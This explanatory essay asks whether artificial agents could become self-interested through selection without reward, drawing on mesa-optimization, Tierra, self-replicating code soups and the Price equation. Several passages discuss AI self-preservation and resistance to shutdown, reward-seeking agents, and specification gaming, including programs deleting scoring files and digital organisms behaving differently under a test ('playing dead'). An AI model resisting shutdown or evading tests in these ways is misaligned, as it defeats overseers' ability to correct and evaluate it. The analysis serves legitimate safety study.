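# Can an artificial agent come to act for itself without being rewarded for it? Selection, selectors and genuine values

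## Rewards, goals, self-interest and selectors

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions to bring about some result. Many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent agent would want to go on existing and would protect itself, even if its designers had never trained it to. This matters for AI safety because a system that protects itself would be harder to correct or switch off. Whether the expectation is right depends on what process could give the system a desire to survive.

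Stockfish, a free chess program, combines great ability with no self-concern. The Stockfish project puts the program's Elo rating, which predicts match scores between players, above that of any human, and version 15.1 passed 4,000 on some rating lists. Yet the program does nothing to keep itself running or to stop a user from deleting it. Its source code contains a loop that reads commands until it reaches the word "quit", and then the program ends.

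Playing better chess would not change this, because Stockfish searches only over chess positions, which consist of pieces, squares and a side to move, and do not include a hard disk. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University project blog, argues more generally that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it, so extra computing power cannot lead the program to pursue that goal outside the space. This holds for Stockfish, but it is a much weaker objection about machines in general, since people can also build agents that plan actions in a computer network or a physical room. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) had this wider kind of machine in mind when he argued that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to copy itself onto other machines unless its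 designers took special precautions.

To mind being deleted, Stockfish would need to represent its own deletion as a possible event, have actions that affect whether it happens, and rank deletion below the alternative. Ordinary engineering could give the first two to an agent with access to its own computer's files. The ranking is harder to explain, and explaining it requires some vocabulary.

### One maze and several vocabularies

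*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy case that distinguishes rewards from goals. An agent learns to move through mazes. It gets 1 point if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise, and in training every door happens to be red. The point is a *reward*, a number that a training process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. A *goal* is a result that the agent represents and acts to bring about.

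To extend the example to a population, suppose a team runs 100 slightly different agents, keeps the ten that reach the most doors in a day, and replaces the hundred with ten copies of each winner. The team's test is the *selector*, which is whatever determines which variants survive and multiply. It is an *external selector* because its criterion comes from outside the population, as a pigeon breeder's does. A variant's *fitness* is the expected number of copies it leaves under that selector, which here is ten times its chance of finishing in the top ten. An agent with a 50% chance has a fitness of 5, compared with a population average of 1.

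"Reach as many doors as possible" is the *meta-objective*, the criterion by which the outer process keeps variants, whether or not any agent represents it. Hubinger and colleagues call this the base objective. A selected agent's own goal, if it has one, is its *inner goal*, which they call the mesa-objective.

The inner goal need not match the meta-objective. As long as all doors are red and nothing else is, an agent that wants doors and an agent that wants red things earn the same rewards and have the same fitness. An agent could also want the reward itself, or want to be copied by the team. The table extends the example to all four goals, assuming that each agent understands its situation and is equally skilled.

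| What the agent wants | Red doors, as in training | A blue door, and a red ball elsewhere | A switch gives the reward without a door, but the team deletes agents that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reach doors | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Ignores the switch |
| To reach red things | Goes to the door | Goes to the ball | Ignores the switch |
| To get the reward | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Uses the switch |
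| To have itself copied | Goes to the door | Goes to the door | Leaves the switch alone |

The agent that wants doors and the agent that wants copies of itself act alike in every column, but only the second is self-interested. To tell them apart, the team would have to change what it selects for, for example by announcing that it will copy the agents that stay away from doors.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that training acts on the behaviour a motive produces, so quite different motives can be equally fit. Its term *fitness-seeker* covers the last two rows of the table, agents that pursue their own selection or something close to its cause. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that such motives deserve attention because they are simple and produce well-rewarded behaviour without roundabout reasoning. This argument does not establish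 how often training produces them.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward will not necessarily want reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and grasping it. The robot may later accurately understand what the button does and still have no motive to press it, because the training never strengthened any thought of pressing it. Turner also rejects the inference from "we selected for X" to "we got something that pursues X". Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but few people try to maximise the number of their genes in the next generation.

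Turner limits the argument to one family of learning methods, and he had not analysed systems that begin as language models. This matters because a language model may know what reward is before anyone starts rewarding it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a reply from the writer Gwern that agents trained with a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do pursue reward. For example, a planner that picks whichever action has the highest predicted reward is built to pursue it. So an agent can come to want reward, but being rewarded is not enough to show that it does.

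Researchers also haven't settled how much internal machinery an inner goal requires. Hubinger and colleagues require an internal search through options, scored against an objective that the system explicitly represents. *The behavioral selection model* requires less, since its "motivations" are descriptions that help predict behaviour and imply nothing about internal mechanisms. Stockfish meets the stricter definition because it searches through moves and scores the results, so it has a goal, although that goal isn't about Stockfish itself.

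### What "self-interest" can mean

Some behaviour preserves a system without being aimed at any goal. A server program that restarts after a crash persists longer than one that does not, but it need not represent its own persistence. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected in advance, without trying to achieve anything. Talk of "selfish" AI often refers to such effects. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of an AI safety textbook, defines selfishness as furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, which a program could do without wanting anything.

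An agent can also protect itself as an *instrumental goal*, one it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. The machine would lose that reason if staying on stopped helping it play good chess.

A system that cared about itself as an end would still do so after that change. A *self-interested goal*, in the strict sense, is a goal about the system's own survival, resources or copies that the system pursues as an end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom draws the same distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He observes that agents with human-like motives often value their own survival as an end, but that a designer could build an artificial agent that does not. It is a further dispute whether such a concern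 would be a *genuine value*, one that belongs to the system and is not merely the purpose of its maker or selector.

The "self" is also harder to define for software than for a person. A person's body, memory and character normally stay together, but software can exist as many identical copies, and deleting one copy of Stockfish leaves the others untouched. Bostrom suggests that agents able to duplicate themselves might care little about any particular copy and a good deal about whether their goals persist. An agent that cares about the number of its copies could therefore accept its own shutdown and still be self-interested.

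### What counts as "without a designer's reward"

On the strictest reading, there is no reward signal. Nothing scores the systems, and some leave more copies than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reports experiments in which RNA molecules multiplied in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, if the two types start in equal numbers, the mutant outnumbers the original by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The experimenters chose the mixture without rewarding any molecule.

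A looser reading allows rewards that don't refer to the system itself. The maze agent gets points for doors and none for surviving. If it came to guard its own existence, the points would be part of the explanation, even though nobody had rewarded self-preservation as such. This condition is easy to break by accident. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want as an end with what they regard as a useful means. A team that adds a point for keeping the battery charged has begun to reward self-maintenance, even if it cares only about doors.

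Evolution can also produce the reward signal. Animals have internal signals that strengthen some behaviour during their lives, and no designer chose what triggers them. In Turner's example, the taste of pizza releases reward in the brain, which makes the decisions that led to the meal more likely next time. Similarly, an outer process could select among artificial agents with different internal reward functions and keep those whose functions happened to help them survive. Such an agent would learn from reward throughout its life, but nobody would have rewarded it, in the sense that no person decided what the reward was for.

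These readings lead to different answers. Evidence that a rewarded agent protects itself in order to do its task is relevant to the looser reading, but it is not evidence about populations that have no reward signal.

### Lewontin's conditions and the orthogonality thesis

In Lewontin's formulation, natural selection requires only that members of a population vary, that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. A trait that meets all three conditions can be expected to evolve. Lewontin stressed that the conditions specify no particular mechanism of inheritance and do not require scarcity. If one of two strains of bacteria divides faster, selection will occur even when both have more broth than they can use.

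Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that the summary is still too simple. Suppose every individual splits into exactly two, but type A does so daily and type B every second day. Each individual leaves the same number of offspring, so the third condition fails, yet A takes over because it multiplies by 2 a day and B by only √2, or about 1.41. After ten days, one A has become 1,024 and one B has become 32. So for anything that copies itself, the number of copies is a safe measure of fitness only over a fixed period. Godfrey-Smith also treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to the theory. The same conditions apply in a breeder's kennel and in the open sea, and they don't specify who or what does the selecting, or whether anything inside the selected systems has a goal.

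The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence rather than selection. Bostrom claims that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can use to count grains of sand as well as to pursue any other goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents can exist with essentially any goal.

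Both are claims about what is possible. They don't establish how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce a self-interested system, and they don't make such a system unlikely. They do imply that being very intelligent doesn't guarantee wanting to live, so self-concern needs some other source.

An artificial agent could come to act for itself without being rewarded for it in several ways. Programs that copy themselves can undergo selection without anyone choosing a criterion. An outside selector, such as a breeder, a test or a market, can select systems for traits that include self-protection, intentionally or not. Either kind of selection may build goals or internal rewards into the systems it keeps. An agent with a goal other than survival may work out that it has to survive to achieve that goal. And a model that learns by imitating human text may pick up the self-concern expressed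 in that text, including in what people have written about machines.

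## Selection with no chosen criterion: programs that copy themselves

Programs that copy themselves can come to behave self-protectively without anyone scoring them. Suppose a computer's memory has room for 1,000 programs. In each round, every program of type A writes one copy of itself, and the computer then deletes programs at random until 1,000 remain. A copying error produces one program of type B, whose shorter copying loop lets it write three copies per round. Each A becomes two before the deletions and each B becomes four, so on average the ratio of B to A doubles every round. If the first few Bs escape deletion by luck, B outnumbers A after about ten rounds, and after twenty only about one A is left.

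Now suppose the computer deletes programs that have made errors before it deletes others. A variant that makes fewer errors stays longer and writes more copies, so it spreads for the same reason that B did. A variant that stops other programs from overwriting it, or one that uses its neighbours' processor time, also spreads for this reason. After enough rounds, most of the programs in memory will hold on to space and avoid deletion, simply because those that did so less left fewer copies.

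### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer that the ecologist Thomas Ray built for programs that copy themselves. Ray wrote the first program, an 80-instruction "ancestor" that does nothing except copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a block of memory that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. A final instruction gives the copy its own simulated processor, and the ancestor begins another copy. The first copy takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813.

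Ray put one ancestor into a memory of about 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. Two routines share out the resources:

- The "slicer" goes round the programs and gives each a small slice of processor time.
- The "reaper" starts deleting programs once memory is about 80% full, when the soup holds around 375 of them. It deletes from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom. A program can move up the queue when it makes an error and down when it succeeds at either of two difficult instructions, so old and faulty programs tend to go first.

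Tierra also introduces mutations. It flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and flips others at random throughout the soup.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. Ray shows how a single flipped bit could produce one by turning the marker for the copying code into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring of that length, which have no copying code. Tierra stops programs from writing in each other's memory but lets them run code they find there, so the parasite used a neighbour's copying code to copy itself. When full-length hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls to copying code failed and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, so their numbers fell until the hosts recovered.

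Some hosts of 79 instructions resisted this parasite, and a parasite of 51 instructions overcame this resistance. Ray also found an 80-instruction "hyper-parasite". When a parasite ran the hyper-parasite's copying code, that code replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

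Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions then spread. They could copy themselves only beside similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass the processor back to its own beginning. Eventually "cheaters" of 27 instructions invaded by lying between two cooperating programs and capturing the processor as it passed.

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that programs also became faster at plain copying. One 22-instruction descendant needed 146 steps per copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. At the end of a 15-billion-step run, Ray found a program that had doubled its share of processor time. Ray had not rewarded this, though a designer who wanted a program to acquire resources might have.

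None of this involves foresight, and the programs that win the competition for memory need not be good for the population. Ray describes two populations that died out shortly after programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions displaced programs of around 400. He suspects that the longer programs could hardly ever copy themselves accurately at Tierra's mutation rate.

### Copying programs from random code

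Ray supplied the first self-copying program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether one would appear without being supplied. Their main experiments use a soup of 131,072 programs, each starting as 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, including two that copy a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it for a limited number of steps and splits it again. A running program can overwrite its partner or itself.

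The number of programs never changes, and no rule determines which ones survive. But if a program happens to copy its own 64 bytes over its partner, there are two such programs in the next epoch, and each can do the same. Seventeen doublings would fill the soup if nothing interfered.

Self-copying programs took over within about 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers with a measure based on compression, since a soup full of copies compresses well. The share rose to about 50% when they switched off random mutation and fixed the sequence of pairings. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 epochs, so the starting soup rarely contained a successful copier. Most copiers disappear before they spread. When the researchers added one handwritten copier to a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

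They concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, largely overturns that conclusion. It used a detector that can recognise a copier before it takes over. The interacting soup produced its first copier after an average of 5 million tested programs. Drawing programs entirely at random took 29 million, but drawing them from a distribution rich in working instructions took only 94,000. This fits with an older finding by Koza, who, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), had found self-copying programs in the language Lisp by random search.

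A copier still has to interact with other programs to spread, because it cannot replace a program it never touches. The 40% figure counts takeovers, so the new result does not overturn it. But the new result suggests that chance is enough to produce the first copier, and that selection explains only what happens afterwards.

The chance that a copier arises depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth that allows a one-byte copier, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no copier arise even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier they managed to write was 60 bytes, far longer than the first copiers that arose in other languages. Yet when they put a handwritten copier into the soup, it often took over.

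They also ran 16-byte programs on an emulated Z80, a real 8-bit processor, and saw several generations of copiers replace one another. Ray had doubted that the languages of real machines could support much evolution, because almost any random change breaks a program written in them. The Z80 result weakens that doubt, at least for very short programs.

### Life and death in place of reward

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) applies natural selection to agents that play games and control simulated robots. Each agent is a small neural network that occupies one cell in a row. At every time step it has some chance of producing a randomly altered copy in a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. An agent that reaches a "death state" disappears. There is no reward, and the agents don't learn during their lives.

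In CartPole, a standard test problem, an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and it dies if the pole tips too far. Schmidgall and Hays used a row of 32 cells. The first 200 agents survived for about 100 time steps on average. The average jumped to 1,500 near the 225th agent, and an agent that never dropped the pole appeared after the 300th. Its descendants filled the row, and deaths stopped.

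The agents improved because those that lived longer had more chances to reproduce. If an agent had a 1 in 100 chance of trying to copy itself at each step, it would average one attempt in a life of 100 steps and fifteen in a life of 1,500.

In several Atari games, surviving turned out to be different from winning:

- In Pong, an agent died when its opponent scored. The population settled on a paddle position from which the opponent's predictable returns kept the rally going forever.
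- In Space Invaders, destroying the last alien ends the game and therefore the agent's life. The evolved agents shot every alien except one and then dodged its fire.
- In Boxing, reaching 100 points ends the match early. Agents that scored quickly gave way to agents that stayed ahead and let the clock run out.

Schmidgall and Hays added a form of hunger to get more useful behaviour. In one version of Pong, agents had to score at regular intervals to stay alive, and their descendants found a position from which they scored occasionally and never conceded a point. Simulated robots received energy for moving forward and died when it ran out.

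### What the experimenters still decided

In none of the three systems did anyone reward self-preservation, but the experimenters fixed a good deal in advance.

| System | Where copying comes from | How a program or agent disappears | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Ray wrote the ancestor | The reaper deletes it | Memory and processor time |
| *Computational Life* | It arises in random code | Another program or a mutation overwrites it | Places in a soup of fixed size |
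| Schmidgall and Hays | The simulator makes the copies | It reaches a death state or runs out of energy | Cells in the row |

Such choices could amount to a hidden criterion, but Ray denies that they do in Tierra. He argues that in most simulations of evolution, the simulator copies the individuals and so applies one fitness function to all of them. Tierra's programs copy themselves, so each program's fitness depends on its surroundings, including the other programs.

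But Ray could still steer programs towards shorter or longer code, without setting a target length, by choosing how the slicer divided time. If every program gets an equal slice, short programs have an advantage because they need fewer steps per copy. A different setting gives longer programs more time, and in one run that favoured length, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions.

We can gauge how much the experimenters decided by checking whether a variant's fitness can change while their rules stay the same. In Tierra, the 45-instruction parasite thrives among ancestors but soon dies out among certain 79-instruction hosts, although the slicer and reaper treat it the same way in both cases. Ray's settings didn't specify parasites or resistance to them.

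In CartPole, by contrast, the death rule means that agents live longer by balancing the pole, whichever other agents are in the row. This rule is therefore close to an outside judge's criterion, even though no judge ranks the agents. The energy rules are closer still, since refilling an agent's energy when it does what the researchers want has much the same effect on the population as rewarding it. These experiments are therefore "without reward" only in a narrow sense.

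In *Computational Life*, the experimenters specified the least about the outcome. They chose the programming language, which largely determined whether a copier would appear, but they did not specify what a successful program should do. Avida, a successor to Tierra, is closer to breeding because, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain, it gives programs extra running time for performing additional computations.

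All three systems are biased towards traits that help a pattern persist and multiply. The experimenters did not have to choose this bias, because it follows from Lewontin's conditions.

### The "self" that selection serves

In Tierra, the reaper generally removes an individual program as it ages, and Ray notes that random mutation would eventually destroy it anyway. The sequence of instructions it passes on can survive it. Selection in these systems therefore favours traits that multiply the sequence, and it favours the survival of an individual program only as far as that helps the sequence multiply.

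The pattern need not be a whole program either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that a copier is usually much shorter than the 64 bytes that contain it. They also ran experiments on a single long tape with no boundaries between programs, and copiers still arose as stretches of code within it. If selection "serves" anything there, it is a string of bytes whose boundaries no one set in advance.

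The difference between pattern and instance matters most when one instance can help others at its own expense. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours this. According to Hamilton's rule, a trait that costs its bearer offspring and gives others more offspring will spread if

rB > C

where C is the number of offspring the bearer loses and B is the number the others gain. The relatedness r measures how much likelier the others are than average members of the population to carry the same trait. It is ½ for full siblings in a species like ours and 1 for exact copies in a population where most individuals are different.

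Suppose a program could make two more copies of itself before the reaper deletes it. If it stops running early, the resources it frees allow three exact copies of it to make one extra copy each. Then C = 2, B = 3 and r = 1, so rB is greater than C and selection favours stopping early. Among full siblings, r would be ½ and rB would be 1.5, which is less than 2, so selection would not favour it. With exact copies, self-sacrifice spreads whenever the total gain is greater than the loss.

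Sacrifice spreads only if its benefits reliably go to copies. If one of the three beneficiaries is a cheater that lacks the trait, average relatedness falls to ⅔, and the gain of ⅔ × 3 = 2 only equals the cost. With two cheaters, the gain is less than the cost, so the trait declines.

Ray attributes the cooperation among his 61-instruction programs to the high relatedness of the population after the hyper-parasites had taken over. He thinks selection favoured cooperation because it allowed programs to be shorter, and these were 24% shorter than the ancestor. This is a weak example of sacrifice, however, because each program benefits and Ray describes no cost to the helper. Tierra shows how cheaters can invade a cooperative group, but it does not demonstrate the sacrifice that Hamilton's rule allows between identical programs (r = 1).

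In principle, though, selection can favour an artificial agent that switches itself off, if its copies benefit enough.

### Wei Dai's puzzle

Hamilton's rule is about which traits spread. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory (an account of how agents should choose), asks instead how a person's concern comes to be about that particular person. People seem to care about themselves more than about others, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

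Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent, each with its own utility function. A utility function is a rule that assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers.

1. The agent values certain perceptions of its own, such as pleasure. It doesn't need a description of itself, because it receives only its own perceptions.
2. The agent values certain states of the world, and its designer writes a detailed description of the agent into its utility function. The description picks out who should benefit.
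3. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until only it is left.

The second design can't explain human selfishness, because people lack the built-in description. The problem with the other two designs is that the agent would want to change its own values. Dai illustrates this for the first design with an agent that is about to be copied. After the copying, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

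Before the copying, the agent regards both copies as its future self, so it hopes the chooser will give the other copy 2 units. After the copying, the chooser feels only its own pleasure. Taking the unit is worth 1 to it and giving is worth 0, so it takes. The original agent can foresee this, so by its own standards it should turn itself into a different kind of agent before it is copied.

One commenter replies that an agent can refer to itself without a description. A pointer, such as a number that gives a position in a file, picks out different data on different computers, and it keeps working if someone moves the whole computer. In the same way, "the person this brain belongs to" could pick out the right person from birth. This seems a good explanation of how people refer to themselves, but it doesn't solve the copying case, because copying leaves two brains and the same pointer picks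 out a different individual in each.

If the units in Dai's two-copies case were extra offspring instead of pleasure, selection would favour giving under Hamilton's rule, because the chooser would lose 1, its exact copy would gain 2, and r = 1. The agent also preferred giving before it was copied. Strict egoists would tend to disappear from a population that regularly faced such choices, provided that the gifts went to copies. Selection would determine which behaviour spreads, but it would not settle whether any individual agent's copy counts as that agent.

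Dai also raises the possibility that a person built on the third plan might decide that it was a mistake to let observations narrow their concern, and try to return to their earlier values. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai draws no conclusion about whether people should do this.

### Copying without a goal

Ray's ancestor has something like the commenter's pointer, since it finds its beginning and end wherever it lies in memory and stores its location and length. But unlike Dai's agents, which rank outcomes, it never compares being copied with any alternative, and nothing in its code represents being deleted. It therefore has no inner goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires a search through options.

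When no host is nearby, the 45-instruction parasite calls copying code that isn't there, produces errors and moves up the reaper's queue. A planner with the goal of copying itself would look for another way. Saying that Tierran programs "try" to multiply fairly describes which variants become common, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular program will do when its usual method fails.

Schmidgall and Hays's networks are harder to judge. Selection could explain why the Space Invaders agent spares the last alien, whether or not it understands that winning would kill it. Networks that happened to spare the last alien would live longer and leave more descendants than networks that shot it. But selection can also produce systems with goals or internal rewards, as it did in animals, so the way these agents arose doesn't rule out a goal.

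An experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could change the game so that sparing the last alien ends the agent's life, give the agent a way to detect the change, and see whether it starts shooting without further selection. Schmidgall and Hays report no such test.

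## Selection by an outside judge: how the criterion shapes the population

When people breed programs, they usually automate the judging. A computer makes slightly altered copies of the current programs, runs and scores each one, deletes the low scorers and copies the high scorers to begin the next round. GenProg, a system for repairing faulty software, works this way. Its user writes tests that a correct program should pass, and the computer produces altered versions of the faulty program. The more tests a version passes, the more offspring it is likely to have.

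Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe GenProg in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* as one of 32 cases they collected from the researchers involved. They call the scoring rule a *fitness function* and compare this kind of selection to horse breeding, where people mate the fastest horses to get faster ones.

At the scoring and copying steps, people decide what to measure, under what conditions, whether to judge programs singly or in groups, and how many copies to make for a given score. They have much less control over the mutation step, because the changes are random and people can only choose among the resulting variants. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of their paper on natural selection and AI, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that Lewontin's conditions leave all of these decisions open.

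### The Price equation

Suppose four equally common programs divide their effort between a task and protecting themselves from deletion. They spend 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of their effort on protection, so the mean is 0.3. The mean in the next generation depends on what determines how many copies each program gets.

George Price, a chemist on the Manhattan Project who later turned to evolutionary theory, found a general equation for such changes. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it is

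Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- z is a parent's value for some trait, here the share of effort it spends on protection. The mean of z over all parents is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that mean from parents to offspring.
- w is a parent's relative fitness. It equals the share of the offspring generation that comes from this parent, divided by the parent's share of its own generation. The average of w is always 1.
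- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which equals the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its own offspring.
- E means the average over all parents. E(wΔz) therefore averages the differences between parents and offspring, and gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

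Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission. Each parent contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, and its offspring have an average trait value of z + Δz, so the offspring mean is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the parents' mean leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz). Since E(w) = 1, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z.

Suppose that copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero. One selector gives programs copies in proportion to their task output, which is 10 × (1 − effort on protection). Under another selector, programs face random deletion and get copies in proportion to their chance of surviving it, which is 0.4 + effort on protection.

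| Effort on protection | Task output | Relative fitness if output counts | Chance of survival | Relative fitness if survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.43 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.14 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 1.14 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.43 |

If the selector judges the four programs by output, the average of w × z is about 0.229. Subtracting 0.3 gives a covariance of about −0.071, so the mean effort on protection falls from 0.3 to 0.229. If the selector judges the same programs by survival instead, the covariance is +0.071 and the mean rises to 0.371.

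Gardner also writes the covariance as a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is that of the best-fitting straight line for fitness against the trait, and the variance measures how much the trait differs between parents. In the example, the variance is 0.05 under both selectors, and the slope is −1.43 for output and +1.43 for survival. The selector determines the slope, but it can only act on variation already in the population. After ten rounds under either selector, about 90% of the programs will be of the type it favours most. But no program will ever spend 0.7 of its effort on protection unless copying errors produce one that does.

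The transmission term can also outweigh the effect of selection. If every copy spent 0.1 more of its effort on protection than its parent did, this term would be +0.1, and mean effort on protection would rise to about 0.329 even though the output judge selects against it.

The two selectors often act together, because a judge can't score a program that no longer exists. Suppose random deletion comes first and the survivors then earn copies in proportion to output. Multiplying the two columns gives expected copies in the ratio 4 : 4.8 : 4.8 : 4. Mean spending on self-protection stays at 0.3, and the two middle programs become more common. If the population had contained only the programs that spend 0 and 0.2, self-protection would have increased. Selection here favours some self-protection even though the judge rewards only output, because a program has to survive to produce any output.

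The predictions in the example come from the assumed rules for output and survival, not from the equation itself. Gardner explains that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms. Some critics have called it empty for that reason, but he defends it as a general definition of selection. A real selector may be badly wrong about which traits its own rule favours.

### Selection follows the score

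In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movements for getting around on land, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, which produced a high speed for a short time. Some turned a somersault to keep moving. To prevent this, each creature had to settle before measurement began.

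According to Lehman and colleagues, Krcah had a similar problem twice when breeding creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Selecting on this score usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that didn't move. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long pole, and they fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

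Sims's and Krcah's intentions had no effect on which creatures reproduced, except through the scores. GenProg's tests had the same weakness. One set checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the target output in certain files. One version deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and all its rivals perfect marks. The Price equation suggests that selection would not spread this trick, although it could spread the empty list. If every version has the same score, each has a relative fitness of 1 and the covariance is zero. Selection can spread an exploit only if it helps the programs that use it more than their competitors.

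These cases can't show how often such failures happen, since Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. They do judge that the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

Charles Ofria wanted his selector to stop a trait from increasing. He was studying how digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, evolve to cope with frequent mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. To exclude this advantage, Ofria had his system pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and delete the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

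Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test, but copied themselves faster than their ancestors outside it. He then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment, but the rates still rose because some organisms performed the useful tasks only part of the time. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors in the normal environment.

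Lehman and colleagues say that the organisms were in effect "playing dead". The phrase fits the outcome, but an organism could do this without representing a test or an observer. It would need only an instruction to stop copying when it receives certain numbers. The test removed mutants that copied quickly during it, while the normal environment multiplied those that copied quickly there, so selection favoured organisms that were slow in the test and fast elsewhere. An outside judge who tries to remove self-serving variants could get the same result, since the judge's test removes only those that behave selfishly during it.

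### Hens judged alone and hens judged together

A score can measure exactly what the breeder wants and still give bad results if the breeder applies it to individuals. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, an article that compares the assessment of scientists with animal breeding, points out that the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop are also the ones that peck and cannibalise the others. Suppose a hen lays 20 more eggs a year by pecking, and each of her eight cage-mates lays 10 fewer. A farmer who wants more eggs and scores hens individually will breed from her, although the cage produces 60 fewer eggs in total.

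*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir 1996) reports an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. The geneticist William Muir housed each family of hens with the same father together in a cage, and kept or rejected the family as a unit.

Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality in these cages fell from 68% to 8.8%. Unselected hens that lived alone had a mortality of 9.1%, so the selected hens were about as safe in a group as unselected hens were alone. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days. Eggs per hen housed, a measure that includes hens that die early, rose from 91 to 237. The rate of laying also rose, from 52% of days to 68%. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer, since survival roughly doubled while the rate of laying rose by only about a third.

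Gardner's account of the Price equation helps explain why this worked. The covariance between a trait and fitness can be divided into a part between groups and a part within them. If a breeder keeps or rejects a whole cage, cage-mates have the same fitness, so the part within groups is zero. A hen that gains by injuring her cage-mates no longer has more offspring than they do, and the damage she causes lowers the chance that the breeder will keep her family.

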